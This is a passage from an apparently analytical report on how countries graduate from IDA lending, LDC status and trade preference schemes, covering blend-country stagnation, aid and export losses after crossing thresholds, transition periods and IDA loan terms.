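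The deputies have the widest discretion, because they decide when a blend country must leave IDA altogether. They consider its economic prospects, risk of debt distress, exposure to shocks, institutions and poverty. The World Bank defends the lack of a fixed timetable by arguing that economic and political progress in many IDA countries is too volatile and fragile for a "mechanical formula", but it expects countries to graduate within a reasonable time. Earlier graduates spent about two funding rounds, or roughly six years, as blend countries, while Papua New Guinea has been one since FY03.

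### Countries that stay above the cut-off

In FY26, 47 of the 78 countries eligible for IDA had incomes above the cut-off, according to Mathiasen and colleagues. This figure makes IDA's exit process look worse than it is, because 23 of the 47 are small economies, and IDA's policy is to lend to them on special terms. The thirteen gap countries and eight larger blend countries are better evidence of how that process works.

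Ten of the thirteen gap countries had passed the income cut-off before 2020. Honduras, now at $3,020 a head, has been above it since 2005. Mathiasen and colleagues compare past incomes with the FY26 cut-off, which is higher in dollars than earlier cut-offs, so some countries probably passed the one then in force even sooner.

Kosovo's income has never been below the cut-off, and at $6,910 it is more than five times the cut-off. IDA has made an exception for Kosovo since independence because two of its neighbours do not formally recognise it. Mathiasen and colleagues think that 18 years of regional stability is enough to justify ending the exception.

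Gap and blend countries received 42 per cent of IDA's resources between FY20 and FY25, while IDA-only countries received 54 per cent. Mathiasen and colleagues call the better-off countries' share disproportionate and argue that it crowds out the poorest. Population explains some of that share, since Nigeria and Pakistan together had about 454 million people in 2022. By the World Bank's figures, IDA's yearly lending in its nineteenth funding round came to only about $12 a head in Nigeria and $8 in Pakistan.

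The way blend countries borrow is a stronger sign that the process has stalled. If blend status were a step toward leaving IDA, the IBRD's share of their loans should rise over time. But the larger blend countries borrowed an average of $7.5 billion a year from IDA and $1.7 billion from the IBRD, and the IBRD's share was under a quarter in every year but one. Nigeria borrowed nothing from the IBRD in three of the six years. Pakistan's IBRD borrowing fell from about $1 billion in FY21 to $240 million in FY25.

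Guyana is the extreme case, having become the first IDA country to reach high-income status in July 2023. Its income was $20,140 a head in 2024, about fifteen times the cut-off, yet IDA still counts it as eligible. In 2023 the World Bank's management proposed considering Guyana for graduation at the end of the twenty-first funding round, in mid-2028, and wanted a transition period because the world economy was weak.

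Management's own evidence could have justified a faster exit for Guyana. The country expected its recoverable oil reserves to exceed 11 billion barrels, fewer than 3 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day, and its debt looked sustainable. The delay takes little money from other borrowers, since small economies and regional projects together receive only about 4 per cent of IDA's resources. But it makes it harder to tell a much poorer country that it must leave IDA.

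### The World Bank's defence of a slow exit

The Bank replies that income overstates a country's readiness when the country faces heavy debt and shocks. In 2023 it reviewed the fourteen active blend countries and recommended none for graduation. Ten came under its debt framework for low-income countries. Of those, three were in debt distress, four at high risk of it, two at moderate risk and only Uzbekistan at low risk. Rating agencies had also downgraded six of the fourteen since 2020. Standard & Poor's cut Cameroon's rating by six notches in August 2023 because the country was late in paying other governments.

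Income can also fall quickly. In 2020 income per head fell by 19.4 per cent in Cabo Verde and 17 per cent in Fiji, both of which depend on tourism. In a federation, national income may be a poor guide to the finances of the governments that would have to take on the new loans. Nigeria's 36 states provide many of its public services, and the World Bank doubts that they could borrow from the IBRD.

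This is a good argument for keeping Cameroon or the Republic of Congo eligible. A government that cannot service its existing debt will not manage better with more expensive loans. Sri Lanka, for example, graduated in FY17, but its finances then collapsed and it was back within six years.

The argument is weaker for Uzbekistan. Its debt risk was low and its credit rating had improved, so the Bank instead cited weak institutions, a poverty rate of 25 per cent, and the cost of completing the country's move to a market economy. Mathiasen and colleagues reply that many middle-income countries have high poverty rates, and they see no compelling reason why Uzbekistan's transition still needs cheap loans.

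The argument has a different problem when the World Bank applies it to small islands, because exposure to hurricanes does not fall as a country grows richer. An island that stays for that reason has no obvious way to qualify for exit. Dominica, Grenada, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines have been blend countries for more than 35 years. The Bank accepts that richer islands cope better with disasters. It proposed concentrating its work there on disaster planning, debt management and tax collection, with graduation to follow some time after the twenty-second funding round, which ends in 2031.

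### The case for firmer milestones

Mathiasen and colleagues want IDA to replace much of this judgment with rules. They complain that IDA uses only two criteria to decide which countries are eligible but many more to decide which are ready to leave. They list eleven exit criteria, including life expectancy, urbanisation and population. In the Bank's review, however, these eleven are inputs to a statistical model that estimates how likely each country is to graduate, not a checklist for the decision. The complaint still has merit, because the Bank's stated reasons for keeping particular countries in 2023 included climate risk, weak institutions and poverty, none of which is a test of eligibility.

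They propose that published criteria, instead of a request from the borrower, should determine when a gap country becomes a blend country. They also want the Bank's partnership framework for each blend country, which sets out its plans there for several years, to include a path to graduation. The Center for Global Development's *Priming the Pump for a Successful IDA22*, a shorter version of their argument, suggests measuring progress by events such as bond sales, raising the IBRD's share of lending over time, and reporting the results to the Bank's shareholders.

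Among blend countries' current frameworks, only Pakistan's mentions graduation. It runs to mid-2035 and forecasts that the country will not graduate in that time. By then Pakistan will have been a blend country for at least 35 years.

To show how rules might work, Mathiasen and colleagues scored IDA's borrowers on three tests:

- income of at least twice the cut-off for two funding rounds;
- a low or moderate risk of debt distress;
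- access to financial markets, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) defines it.

Kosovo and Uzbekistan pass all three tests and would move to ordinary IBRD loans. Guyana would too, because of its high income. Thirteen countries pass two tests and would move to the IBRD with a mix of ordinary loans and a new kind on easier terms. Countries that pass only one would stay in IDA and borrow more from the IBRD.

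The scenario has some odd results. Benin, at $1,430 a head, is barely above the cut-off, but it would leave IDA because it can sell bonds and its debt risk is moderate. Nicaragua, at $2,510, would stay. Eleven of the thirteen countries in the middle group do not have market access on the IMF's definition. One of them is Honduras, whose two recent bond issues Mathiasen and colleagues cite elsewhere as a reason for the Bank to reconsider its credit. Whether Honduras counts as having market access depends on how strict a definition the Bank adopts, and somebody would have to choose it. Mathiasen and colleagues present this as one possible scenario and say they do not want to be too prescriptive.

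Ending the borrower's control over the credit assessment is the easiest of these changes to defend. A government could no longer delay the assessment by declining to request it. The IBRD could still find that a country is not creditworthy, and the country would then stay in IDA.

### Who gains and who pays when a country stays

The borrower gains most obviously, because it keeps its cheaper loans. The IBRD also gains, because it avoids taking on weaker borrowers that might hurt its AAA credit rating. However, it has room for more of them. Its equity is about 21.4 per cent of its loans, above the minimum of 18 per cent, and Mathiasen and colleagues estimate that this gap gives it about $100 billion of extra lending capacity.

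IDA has a financial interest in keeping its stronger borrowers. Blend countries supply about a third of the loan repayments that IDA receives and lends out again, and their better credit supports IDA's borrowing on financial markets. The borrower and both of its lenders therefore have reasons to leave things as they are, and the country stays if none of them acts.

A smaller IDA allocation hurts the poorest borrowers most because they rely on IDA most. In FY24 it supplied about 31 per cent of the external finance of IDA-only countries, compared with 19 per cent for gap countries and 13 per cent for blend countries. Donors are unlikely to make up the difference. Their pledges to the latest funding round were flat, and the US administration has asked Congress to cut the annual US contribution from $1.07 billion to $867 million.

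Moving countries out sooner would also strain the IBRD's finances. Mathiasen and colleagues estimate that their scenario would shift about $10 billion of lending a year to the IBRD and, because the loans would be on softer terms, reduce its income by about $1 billion a year. They also estimate that the IBRD could add only about $10 billion of lending a year over the next five years without falling below its minimum ratio, so the shift would leave little spare capacity for its existing borrowers. But they argue that a wider mix of borrowers would help the IBRD, because ten countries account for 56 per cent of its exposure and that concentration limits how much more it can lend them.

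IDA would also lose repayments as countries left. Mathiasen and colleagues expect the poorest countries to have more to borrow at first and to feel this loss after two funding rounds, or about six years.

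## What countries lose when they cross the line

Governments try to stay in these schemes because they expect leaving to be costly, and the cost depends partly on how suddenly the benefits stop. A cliff effect is a sharp loss of benefits after a small move across a threshold. A country whose income rises from $10 below a line to $10 above it has hardly changed, but it may lose much of its aid or face a full tariff on its main export.

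Three things can leave a country worse off after it crosses the line. The scheme's own rules may cut the benefit, as when an importer restores its normal tariff. Other donors may use the same threshold and cut their help too, although no rule of the scheme requires it. And the country's growth may slow for unrelated reasons, for example because it crossed at the height of a boom. A simple before-and-after comparison mixes these effects, so the most useful studies separate them.

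### Aid after the IDA cut-off

The best-known study of the IDA line, *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016), covers 35 countries whose income rose past the cut-off between 1987 and 2010, including China, India, Ghana and Albania. After a country crossed, aid from all donors combined fell by about 59 per cent relative to GNI. The estimate is based on eight three-year periods that roughly match IDA's funding rounds, and it controls for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all countries in the same period, and each country's income and population.

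They estimated the fall separately for each group of donors. The table below gives their results as percentages and multiplies each fall by the group's share of total aid, which shows roughly how much each group contributed to the overall fall.

| Donor | Share of total aid | Fall after crossing | Contribution to the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | 9% | 92% | 8 points |
| DAC governments | 67% | 62% | 41 points |
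| Other multilateral agencies | 23% | 53% | 12 points |
| Other governments | 2% | 89% | 2 points |

The contributions add up to 63 points rather than 59 because each row is a separate estimate. IDA accounted for only about an eighth of the fall, even though crossing its threshold triggered the decline. About two-thirds came from the governments in the Development Assistance Committee, whose eligibility rule ends aid at a far higher income.

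These estimates are imprecise. Given the standard error, the total could have fallen by anywhere from 36 to 73 per cent. The estimate for IDA's own lending is even less precise and barely meets the weakest conventional threshold for statistical significance. The estimate for other governments does not meet any.

In the raw averages, aid fell much less, from 8.5 per cent of GNI in the periods up to and including the crossing to 7.4 per cent afterwards. The difference from the regression's 59 per cent drop probably reflects which countries the averages contain. Countries that crossed early, such as Kiribati in 1988, supply many of the later observations, and small island states receive a lot of aid for their size. The regression is the better way to measure a sudden drop because it compares each country with its own past and with what other countries received at the same time. But a country's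 aid will not necessarily fall by exactly 59 per cent.

### Why other donors follow IDA

Some donors, including the African Development Bank and the Asian Development Bank, use IDA's income line in their own eligibility rules, according to Galiani and colleagues. Others take a crossing as a sign that a country needs less help. That information is free and public, and a donor with a fixed budget always has poorer countries asking for the money.

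Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own. IDA provides less than a tenth of the typical recipient's aid, so its withdrawal would be easy to absorb if other donors carried on as before. Aid falls sharply because many donors react to the same number, and none of them has to consider the combined effect.

This complicates the World Bank's picture of a gradual exit through the gap and blend categories. Formal graduation is slow. Albania crossed the line in 1999 and graduated in 2008, Armenia crossed in 2003 and graduated in 2014, and Bolivia crossed in 1997 and was still borrowing from IDA in 2015. But the large fall in aid came in the funding round after the crossing, years before most of these countries formally left. IDA's rules can make the end of eligibility gradual, but they don't govern what other donors do in the meantime.

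IDA's lending may not have been very gradual either, if the 92 per cent figure is close to right. That average gives a lot of weight to countries that stopped borrowing almost completely, as China and Egypt did after graduating in 1999. It also describes the period before 2011. Gap and blend countries have since received a large share of IDA's resources, so the drop in IDA lending is probably gentler now.

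### What the lost aid does to growth

Measuring the effect of aid on growth is hard because each influences the other. Donors often give more to countries in trouble, which can make aid look useless or harmful. A competent government may both attract more aid and run a faster-growing economy, which can make aid look more effective than it is.

Economists deal with this by looking for an "instrument", something that changes aid but affects growth only through aid. Galiani and colleagues used the IDA income threshold. The World Bank chose it to ration scarce money, and nothing in particular happens to an economy at that income, so a change in growth after a country crosses it plausibly comes from the lost aid.

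Galiani and colleagues first predicted each country's aid from its income, its population and whether it had crossed the line at least two periods earlier. They then compared growth with predicted instead of actual aid. This leaves out changes in aid that came from wars, elections or a donor's reaction to a crisis.

They found that a 1 per cent increase in a country's ratio of aid to GNI raises annual growth per head by 0.031 percentage points. Aid averaged 9 per cent of GNI at the time of crossing, so raising it to 10 per cent is an increase of about 11 per cent, which adds roughly 0.35 points of growth (11 × 0.031). Without the instrument, the estimate from the same data is only 0.12 to 0.14 points, partly because aid statistics contain many errors, which tend to hide any effect.

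The estimated loss from the crossing as a whole is about 2.4 percentage points of growth a year, which is very large for countries that grew by 2.9 per cent a year on average. The countries in the sample still grew faster after crossing than before, because the later years were better for developing countries generally. Their growth rose less than it otherwise would have, and most governments would not have noticed a slump.

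The lost growth seems to come mainly from lower investment. One more point of aid raised investment by 0.54 per cent of GDP, although the estimate is mostly not statistically significant. These countries needed about two dollars of capital to produce a dollar of yearly output, so the extra investment would add 0.27 points of growth, which is most of the 0.35-point effect.

### How far to trust the growth estimate

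The design fails if countries crossed the line because of temporary booms. If high oil prices had pushed a country over the threshold, its growth would slow when prices fell, whether or not it lost aid. Galiani and colleagues tested for this in several ways. They controlled for growth in earlier periods. They also predicted when each country would have crossed from the incomes of a weighted mix of other aid recipients, so that a boom at home could not affect the predicted date. The predicted period differed from the real one for 10 of the 35 countries, but the estimated effect of aid was slightly larger.

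Manipulated income figures would be another problem. If governments understated income to keep their aid, many countries would sit just below the line and few just above it. Galiani and colleagues checked 112 countries and found no such bunching. Widespread manipulation is therefore unlikely, though a few statistics offices may have delayed surveys that could have shown higher income.

The method also assumes that crossing the line affects growth only through the amount of aid, which is harder to test. Crossing can also change the terms of aid. Official aid statistics count a dollar of cheap loans the same as a dollar of grants, so a country whose grants were replaced by equal loans would show no loss of aid. If harder terms also slow growth, the method attributes that damage to the drop in the amount of aid. It is therefore safer to read the 0.35 as the effect of the whole change on growth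 than as the return on an extra dollar of aid.

The estimate also covers only the first few years after each crossing and countries that had grown enough to cross. Galiani and colleagues point out that cuts may do more harm than increases do good, because governments have to abandon projects halfway. That would make the result more relevant to graduation, which is always a cut, and less relevant to the general debate about aid.

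*Aid and Growth at the Regional Level* (Dreher and Lohmann, 2015) used the same IDA threshold and found no causal effect of aid on growth. It covered 478 provinces and almost 8,400 districts in 21 countries, and measured growth by the brightness of lights at night. Its instrument combined whether a country had passed the IDA threshold with how likely each region was to receive aid. Districts with more aid grew faster, but the relationship disappeared when the analysis isolated the part of aid that depended on the threshold.

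The two results can both be right. Dreher and Lohmann studied only World Bank aid, a small part of the total, and compared regions with one another. If aid works through the national budget, for example by paying teachers everywhere or keeping interest rates down, it helps every region, and a comparison between regions cannot detect the effect. But their result weakens the idea that individual projects make the places around them grow, which is how many people imagine aid works.

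Most other estimates for whole countries are lower than the 0.35 found at the IDA line. Clemens and colleagues, in a 2012 study that many economists treat as a benchmark, estimated that each point of aid adds 0.1 to 0.2 points of growth. Dreher and Langlotz used changes in the party make-up of donor governments as their instrument and found no significant effect. A country that crosses the IDA line probably loses some growth, but 0.35 is at the high end of what the evidence supports.

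### Exports after the EU's 2014 reform

When a country loses trade preferences, the direct loss is easier to calculate because the importer goes back to charging its normal tariff. Exporters' losses depend on the size of that tariff, whether they had been using the preference, and whether they have another route to preferential access.

The EU's 2014 reform is the largest natural test. It removed preferences from territories administered by the EU or other rich countries, countries with another trade agreement with the EU, and countries that had met the three-year income test, but only the last group graduated.

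*Impact of Losing Preferential Status* (Pradhan, 2020) compares exports of eligible products from 52 of the excluded countries and territories with those from 82 that stayed in the scheme, before and after the reform, using data from 2010 to 2017. It controls in detail for trends in particular countries and products. Exports of eligible products from the excluded countries fell by 1.6 per cent, and countries that had exported more to the EU before the reform lost more. Pradhan found no sign that exporters made up the difference with new kinds of goods or in other markets. The published version, *Trading without special treatment* (Pradhan, 2025), reaches the same conclusions.

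The average fall of 1.6 per cent is small, but it includes many countries for which little changed. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Volmer (2022), in *EU trade policy reform*, counted 103 countries that had lost their preferences by 2018. They found a significant fall in exports, but a trade agreement with the EU cancelled it out. They argue that the threat of removal gives the EU leverage, because a country about to lose its preferences has a reason to negotiate. A country without a trade agreement probably loses more than Pradhan's average.

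The losses are much larger for products that had depended on the preference. In *The Trade Impact of Surprise Graduations from the EU's GSP scheme*, Borchert and Di Ubaldo (2024) studied product graduation, in which the EU withdraws preferences from goods whose exports have done well. Those exports might have slowed anyway, so they used withdrawals that followed from the 2014 reform and that exporters could not realistically have foreseen. After three years, exports of the affected goods had fallen by nearly 35 per cent on average. India's fell by 24 per cent and Nigeria's by 67 per cent.

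They also found that exports of closely related products outside the preference scheme nearly doubled as firms redirected their production. This can be consistent with Pradhan's finding that exporters did not diversify, because she measured diversification by broad product headings, and switching to a slightly different item under the same heading would not change her measure. A factory can often make such a switch in a few months, whereas moving into a new industry takes years.

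American product graduation has a similar record. Pradhan cites Hakobyan's work on products that exceeded the competitive need limits between 1997 and 2009. Their share of US imports dropped in the first year after exclusion and kept falling in the next two.

### Sudden withdrawals as cleaner evidence

Cases where a country loses preferences over its conduct can be even better evidence of what a preference is worth, because the grantor's decision does not depend on how well the country's exports were doing.

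Albornoz, Brambilla and Ornelas (2026), in *Firm export responses to tariff hikes*, studied a dispute between Argentina and the United States over drug patents. In April 1997 the United States withdrew duty-free treatment from 123 Argentine products, about a third of Argentina's exports under GSP. Firms had only a few months' warning. None of the products were medicines, which GSP did not cover. They ranged from chemicals to furniture, and neither import levels nor import growth explains why the United States chose them.

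The average tariff on the Argentine products that lost their preference rose from zero to 3.6 per cent. Their share of Argentina's exports to the United States then fell by between 34 and 54 per cent, depending on the method. This is a large fall for such a small tariff, but part of it occurred because Argentine firms moved into products that had kept their preference, which raised total exports and so lowered the affected products' share.

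The firm-level results matter more for graduation. Some firms stopped selling to the United States altogether, including firms that also made products the tariff did not affect. Others kept selling there but replaced the affected goods with new ones. The firms that left the American market also became less likely to export to other countries, where tariffs had not changed.

Albornoz and colleagues explain this through fixed costs. A firm pays once to develop a product and learn how to export, and it spreads that cost over all its markets. When one large market becomes less profitable, sales to the rest may no longer cover the cost. Losing a preference can therefore reduce exports to other countries too, and a government that looks only at trade with the country that granted the preference will underestimate the loss.

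Studies of other withdrawals also find that trade fell. The EU removed Belarus's preferences in 2007 over labour rights, and *The Impact of Trade Preferences Removal*, by Gnutzmann and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan, estimates that affected trade fell by 26 to 29 per cent. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, estimates that American imports from GSP countries with no other preferences fell by 10.5 per cent after the whole programme lapsed in 2020. Congress had often refunded duties after earlier lapses, so some importers may have kept buying in the hope of a refund.

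Ethiopia is a more dramatic but less reliable example. Its exports to the United States grew by 13.6 per cent a year before it lost its AGOA preferences in 2022 and shrank by 10.2 per cent a year afterwards. UNCTAD also counts 18 foreign companies that left between 2022 and 2025. But the war that led to the loss of preferences would have driven away investors too, so these figures alone don't isolate the effect of the tariff.

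### The cost of a threat

Exporters can lose trade before they cross any line, because they know it is there. In 2014 the EU exempted GSP+ countries from product graduation and left their tariffs unchanged. According to *Go ahead and trade* (2020), EU imports from these countries rose by about 45 per cent on average as a result.

The effect is surprisingly large for a change that lowered no tariff, and other factors may have contributed in so small a group of countries. The reasoning is sound, though. A firm will hesitate to invest in a factory or pursue a European buyer if success could end the preference that made the investment worthwhile. A threshold based on market share therefore penalises the growth that the preference is supposed to encourage.

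### Forecasts for Bangladesh and Nepal

Estimates of what Bangladesh could lose by leaving the LDC list are forecasts. The countries that have already left offer little guidance, and none of them had a clothing industry like Bangladesh's. Equatorial Guinea sold mainly oil, which faces little or no tariff anyway, and Bhutan still has its access to the EU market.

Bekkers and Cariola (2024), in *The impact of LDC graduation on trade*, forecast that twelve countries would lose more than $6 billion of exports, or 6 per cent, if they left the LDC list and lost its trade preferences. Bangladesh's exports would fall by 14 per cent, mostly because it would export less clothing to the European Union. Myanmar and Solomon Islands, the next most affected, would each lose about 4 per cent of their exports.

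Their model treats each product separately and assumes that buyers see the same product from different countries as similar but not identical. When the tariff on Bangladeshi T-shirts rises, European buyers shift some orders to other suppliers, and Bangladeshi factories sell more elsewhere. For an exporter that sells only to one market and is too small to affect prices there, the model comes down to two relationships:

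- buyers' demand is proportional to [p × (1 + t)]^(−σ)
- the exporter's supply is proportional to p^η

Here p is the price the exporter receives, t is the tariff, σ measures how readily buyers switch suppliers, and η measures how readily exporters change their output. Setting demand equal to supply shows that a new tariff multiplies the exporter's price by (1 + t)^(−σ/(σ+η)) and the quantity by (1 + t)^(−ση/(σ+η)).

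Suppose a country sells 100 million shirts a year at $5 each, duty-free, and the tariff goes up to 10 per cent. If σ and η are both 4, the exporter's price falls to $4.77 while the buyer pays $5.24. Sales fall to about 83 million shirts, and export earnings go from $500 million to $394 million. A 10 per cent tariff has cost the country 21 per cent of its earnings. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions, which are illustrative here:

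| Buyers' switching (σ) | Exporters' response (η) | Price received | Shirts sold | Export earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −5% | −17% | −21% |
| 4 | 1 | −7% | −7% | −14% |
| 8 | 4 | −6% | −22% | −27% |

Many exporters also do not claim a preference, and so lose nothing when it ends, because the paperwork and the rules on where materials come from cost more than the tariff. If exporters had claimed duty-free entry for only 80 per cent of the shirts, the average tariff would already have been 2 per cent. With σ and η at 4, going from 2 to 10 per cent would cut earnings by 17 per cent instead of 21. Bekkers and Cariola used records of how much each country claims. Assuming that every exporter claimed everything would have overestimated the twelve countries' losses by 30 per cent.

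Bekkers and Cariola estimate that Nepal's exports would be 20 per cent higher if its firms made full use of their LDC preferences, one of the largest such gaps in the group. Nepal therefore has much less to lose in current sales than its tariff treatment suggests, and mostly gives up trade that better use of the preferences might have created. Bangladesh's clothing firms, by contrast, already claim their preferences for most of what they send to the EU, so the tariff would apply to existing orders.

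The forecast could understate Bangladesh's losses. In the model, exporters who lose sales in Europe sell more in other markets, but the Argentine evidence suggests that some firms would instead stop exporting. An earlier study of Bangladeshi clothing, by Cherkashin and colleagues, found that better European preferences would increase sales to the United States as well as to Europe, because they bring more firms into exporting. By the same mechanism, losing preferences would reduce sales to both markets.

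The loss also depends on what replaces EBA once the EU's transition period ends. If Bangladesh qualifies for GSP+, its clothing stays duty-free and most of the European part of the loss disappears. Under standard GSP, its clothing would face a reduced tariff, but Bangladesh may well be above the market-share limit for clothing, and then its main export would go from no tariff to the full tariff.

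Poorer LDCs would gain little from Bangladesh's loss. Bekkers and Cariola found that these LDCs' exports would rise only slightly, partly because the graduating countries would sell more in other markets and compete with them there. If many more countries left the LDC list, the gain would be about four times larger but still small. Unlike IDA's money, a tariff preference is not a fixed sum that countries share, so withdrawing it from one LDC does little for the others.

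## Transition periods and gradual withdrawal

Few schemes cut a country off as soon as it crosses the eligibility threshold. Some give notice years ahead, some continue the benefit for a while after exit, some reduce it in steps, and some help with the adjustment. Officials tend to call all of these measures "transition", but they do different things, and each body can use only those its powers allow. The UN decides when a country leaves the LDC list but has little say over the benefits that other governments attach to LDC status, so it mainly gives notice. The EU sets its own tariffs and can keep them low for some time after a country exits. IDA sets the terms of its loans and can harden them gradually.

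### Notice before leaving the LDC list

A country normally leaves the LDC list three years after the General Assembly acts on the recommendation. During those three years, its government draws up a smooth transition strategy, a plan for managing without LDC benefits. The government works out which benefits its exporters and ministries use, asks trading partners and donors which of those benefits will continue, and decides how to replace the rest.

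A country's transition plan binds only its own government. In resolution 67/221 of 2012, the UN General Assembly stressed that leaving the LDC list should not disrupt a country's progress, but the Assembly cannot make importers keep their tariffs low. Some benefits end when a country loses LDC status, including the exemption from WTO patent rules on medicines. Advance notice therefore helps only to the extent that governments and firms use the time to prepare.

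Bangladesh is due to leave the UN's list of least developed countries on 24 November 2026, after five years of notice. The *Bangladesh Graduation Readiness Assessment*, by the UN office for the least developed countries (UN-OHRLLS), distinguishes eligibility from readiness. A country is eligible when its scores pass the thresholds, and ready when its institutions and economy can absorb the loss of support without a setback. Bangladesh is clearly eligible, but its readiness is much less certain because about three-quarters of its goods exports enter other markets duty-free under trade preferences. According to UN-OHRLLS, no other country leaving the list has depended on these preferences to a comparable degree.

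The office examined Bangladesh's readiness only after the 2024 review, when more than two of the five years had passed. The UN tests eligibility repeatedly before it sets a graduation date, but readiness plays no formal part in the decision. A government that turns out to be unready can only ask for more time, as Bangladesh has done.

Advance notice may also cause part of the loss before access ends. An investor choosing a site for a clothing factory in 2024 could see that Bangladesh's duty-free access had an end date and that Cambodia's did not yet. Exporters suffer losses from the mere threat of losing a preference, which suggests that this risk is real, though nobody seems to have measured it for LDC graduation.

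### Continued access to the EU and British markets

The EU lets a country keep its Everything But Arms tariffs for at least three years after it leaves the LDC list, and Bhutan will have had four. Britain's scheme has a similar three-year extension. If Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal leave in November 2026, they will keep duty-free access to the EU at least until the end of 2029, according to the European Commission.

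Countries that leave the EU scheme because of their income have a less gradual exit than LDCs. Indonesia gets about eighteen months between its third upper-middle-income classification and the end of its preferences. It then goes straight to the EU's ordinary tariffs, whereas an LDC has two levels of preference below its own.

Suppose the return of tariffs will cost a country $100 million a year permanently. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the present value of that loss is $2 billion. A three-year delay alone reduces it by 14 per cent, to $1.73 billion. Five years of notice followed by a three-year extension would reduce it by 32 per cent, to about $1.35 billion. The country still bears most of the loss unless it uses the time to become less dependent on the preference or to qualify for another one.

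For most LDCs, the alternative to EBA would be GSP+. An applicant must pass the vulnerability test and ratify the 32 conventions, which now include ones on disability rights, labour inspection and organised crime. From January 2027 it must also submit a plan of action to implement them and accept monitoring afterwards. The three-year extension of EBA access is therefore also a deadline for reform, because a government that has not passed the necessary laws by the time it ends will fall to standard GSP. Countries that already have GSP+ have until the end of 2028 to reapply.

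The new regulation also makes preferences at every level easier to lose. The European Commission can now withdraw them for serious and systematic violations of the conventions on the environment and good governance, as well as those on human rights and labour, and it has an urgent procedure for grave cases. It can also act against a country that does not cooperate in taking back its nationals who are in the EU without permission, although this condition applies to LDCs two years later than to other countries. Exporters planning beyond the extension have to allow for the risk that their government will fail to meet one of these conditions.

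Clothing exporters often have trouble with the rules of origin, which require a certain amount of the work on a product to take place in the beneficiary country. The regulation lets a country ask to count materials from another country as its own. The country must show that this serves its development, that it cannot meet the rules otherwise, and that other countries, especially those in EBA, would not suffer. The last condition could be hard for Bangladesh to meet, because its closest competitors include countries that are still LDCs.

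### IDA's ladder of terms

IDA's loan terms become less generous as a country moves from one borrowing category to the next. Lenders compare these terms by calculating the "grant element" of a loan, the share that amounts to a gift. Under IDA's interest-free 40-year credit, a country that borrows $100 repays nothing for eleven years and then $3.45 a year until the fortieth. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, those repayments are worth about $30.50 on the day of the loan, so the grant element is about 69.5 per cent.

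Mathiasen and colleagues made this calculation for each kind of loan on the terms of April 2026.

| Terms | Interest or service charge | Repayment period (grace period) | Grant element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | – | – | 100% |
| 40-year credit | 0% | 40 years (11) | 69% |
| Small-economy credit | 1.25% | 40 years (10) | 51% |
| Regular credit | 1.28% | 31 years (6) | 43% |
| Blend credit, fixed rate | 2.11% | 25 years (5) | 30% |
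| IBRD loan, cheapest group | Market rate plus 0.73–1.43 points | 5–20 years (varies) | 3.5–6% |

IDA-only countries get grants or credits depending on their risk of debt distress. The World Bank's *IDA Financial Products* (2024) included credits of 38 and 50 years, but the table in *IDA Terms* (2026) lists only the shorter ones. IDA has therefore changed the terms even for its poorest borrowers.

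A country loses more of its grant element when it graduates than when it moves to blend terms. Moving from regular to blend credits takes away 13 points. Graduating and borrowing only from the IBRD takes away at least 24 of the remaining 30. The country's interest rate also changes from fixed to floating. At the average market rate of the past five years, a 20-year IBRD loan would cost about 4.7 per cent a year, more than twice the blend rate. Blend countries can now choose a floating rate too, but the World Bank sets it 2.5 points below the IBRD's and caps it at 5 per cent.

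The IBRD softens its terms slightly for recent graduates. It puts them in its cheapest price group, which spares them the higher charges that other borrowers pay on long loans. The World Bank's *IDA Financial Products* (2026) lists Moldova and Mongolia, which left IDA in 2020, in that group, and India, which left in 2014, in the next. The difference between the two groups is at most 0.2 percentage points a year, or $200,000 on a loan of $100 million.

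India went through several of these steps. It accepted shorter loans in the funding round that donors negotiated in 2010, according to the development policy blog Devpolicy (2011). It graduated in the Bank's 2014 fiscal year and later became one of the IBRD's largest borrowers, as ISAS (2024), a Singapore research institute, notes. The Indian trade magazine Infrastructure Today reported that the Bank would also lend to India until 2021 at rates between IDA's and the market's.

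That last step is poorly documented. The World Bank lists six countries that received exceptional access to IDA in the twenty years to 2023, and India is not among them. All six cases were emergencies, so the list may leave out support that donors planned as part of a graduation. Moldova and Mongolia are on it because the pandemic struck as they were leaving IDA. Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Ukraine received help with war, refugees or the collapse of an industry.

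### Doubling the repayments on old loans

Graduation also affects the loans a country already has. Most IDA credits since 1987 include a clause that lets IDA demand faster repayment once the borrower is better off. Under the World Bank's *Development Financing Agreement* (2005) with Burkina Faso, a typical example, IDA may double every remaining instalment if the country's income per head has been above the eligibility level for three consecutive years, the IBRD considers the country creditworthy, and the country has had at least five years' grace. IDA's executive directors must approve the change after considering the state of the country's economy.

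An earlier version of the clause was probably slower to take effect. A copy in Law Insider, a database of contract clauses, required the country to exceed a fixed threshold of $790 a head in 1985 prices for five consecutive years. The World Bank amended the clause in 1996.

A borrower can ask to pay interest instead of the larger instalments, or to combine the two. IDA sets the interest rate so that it gains the same either way.

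Suppose a $100 million credit follows Burkina Faso's schedule. Every six months, the country repays 1 per cent of the credit from October 2015 to April 2025, then 2 per cent until April 2045. If it grows quickly, graduates and faces the clause from October 2030, it will still owe $60 million at that point. The table includes IDA's service charge of 0.75 per cent a year and gives values as of April 2030, discounted at 5 per cent.

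| | Old schedule | Doubled instalments | Interest instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal every six months | $2m | $4m | $2m |
| Interest | None | None | About 1.8% a year |
| Last payment | April 2045 | October 2037 | April 2045 |
| Total still to pay | $63.5m | $61.8m | $71.7m |
| Value in April 2030 | $44.8m | $51.2m | $51.2m |

Either option costs the country about $6.5 million in value, but doubling the instalments takes an extra $4 million from its budget in the first year, while the interest takes only about $1 million. A finance minister worried about the next few budgets should prefer the interest. Yet according to IFAD's *Accelerated Repayment and Voluntary Prepayment Framework* (2020), 87 per cent of the borrowers that have faced such clauses at other lenders chose to double their repayments. IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development, does not explain why. One likely reason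 is that doubling slightly reduces the total bill, while the interest adds more than $8 million over fifteen years. The choice also suggests that most of these governments could afford the larger repayments.

IDA first used the clause in the funding round that began in 2011. Graduates' early repayments helped that round raise a record $49 billion, and according to Devpolicy, China, Egypt, Equatorial Guinea and Indonesia were among those that agreed to them. By late 2023, eighteen countries had faced the clause, and IDA had cancelled it only for Sri Lanka, in 2022. Under the Burkina Faso agreement, IDA may likewise restore the old schedule if the borrower's economy deteriorates significantly.

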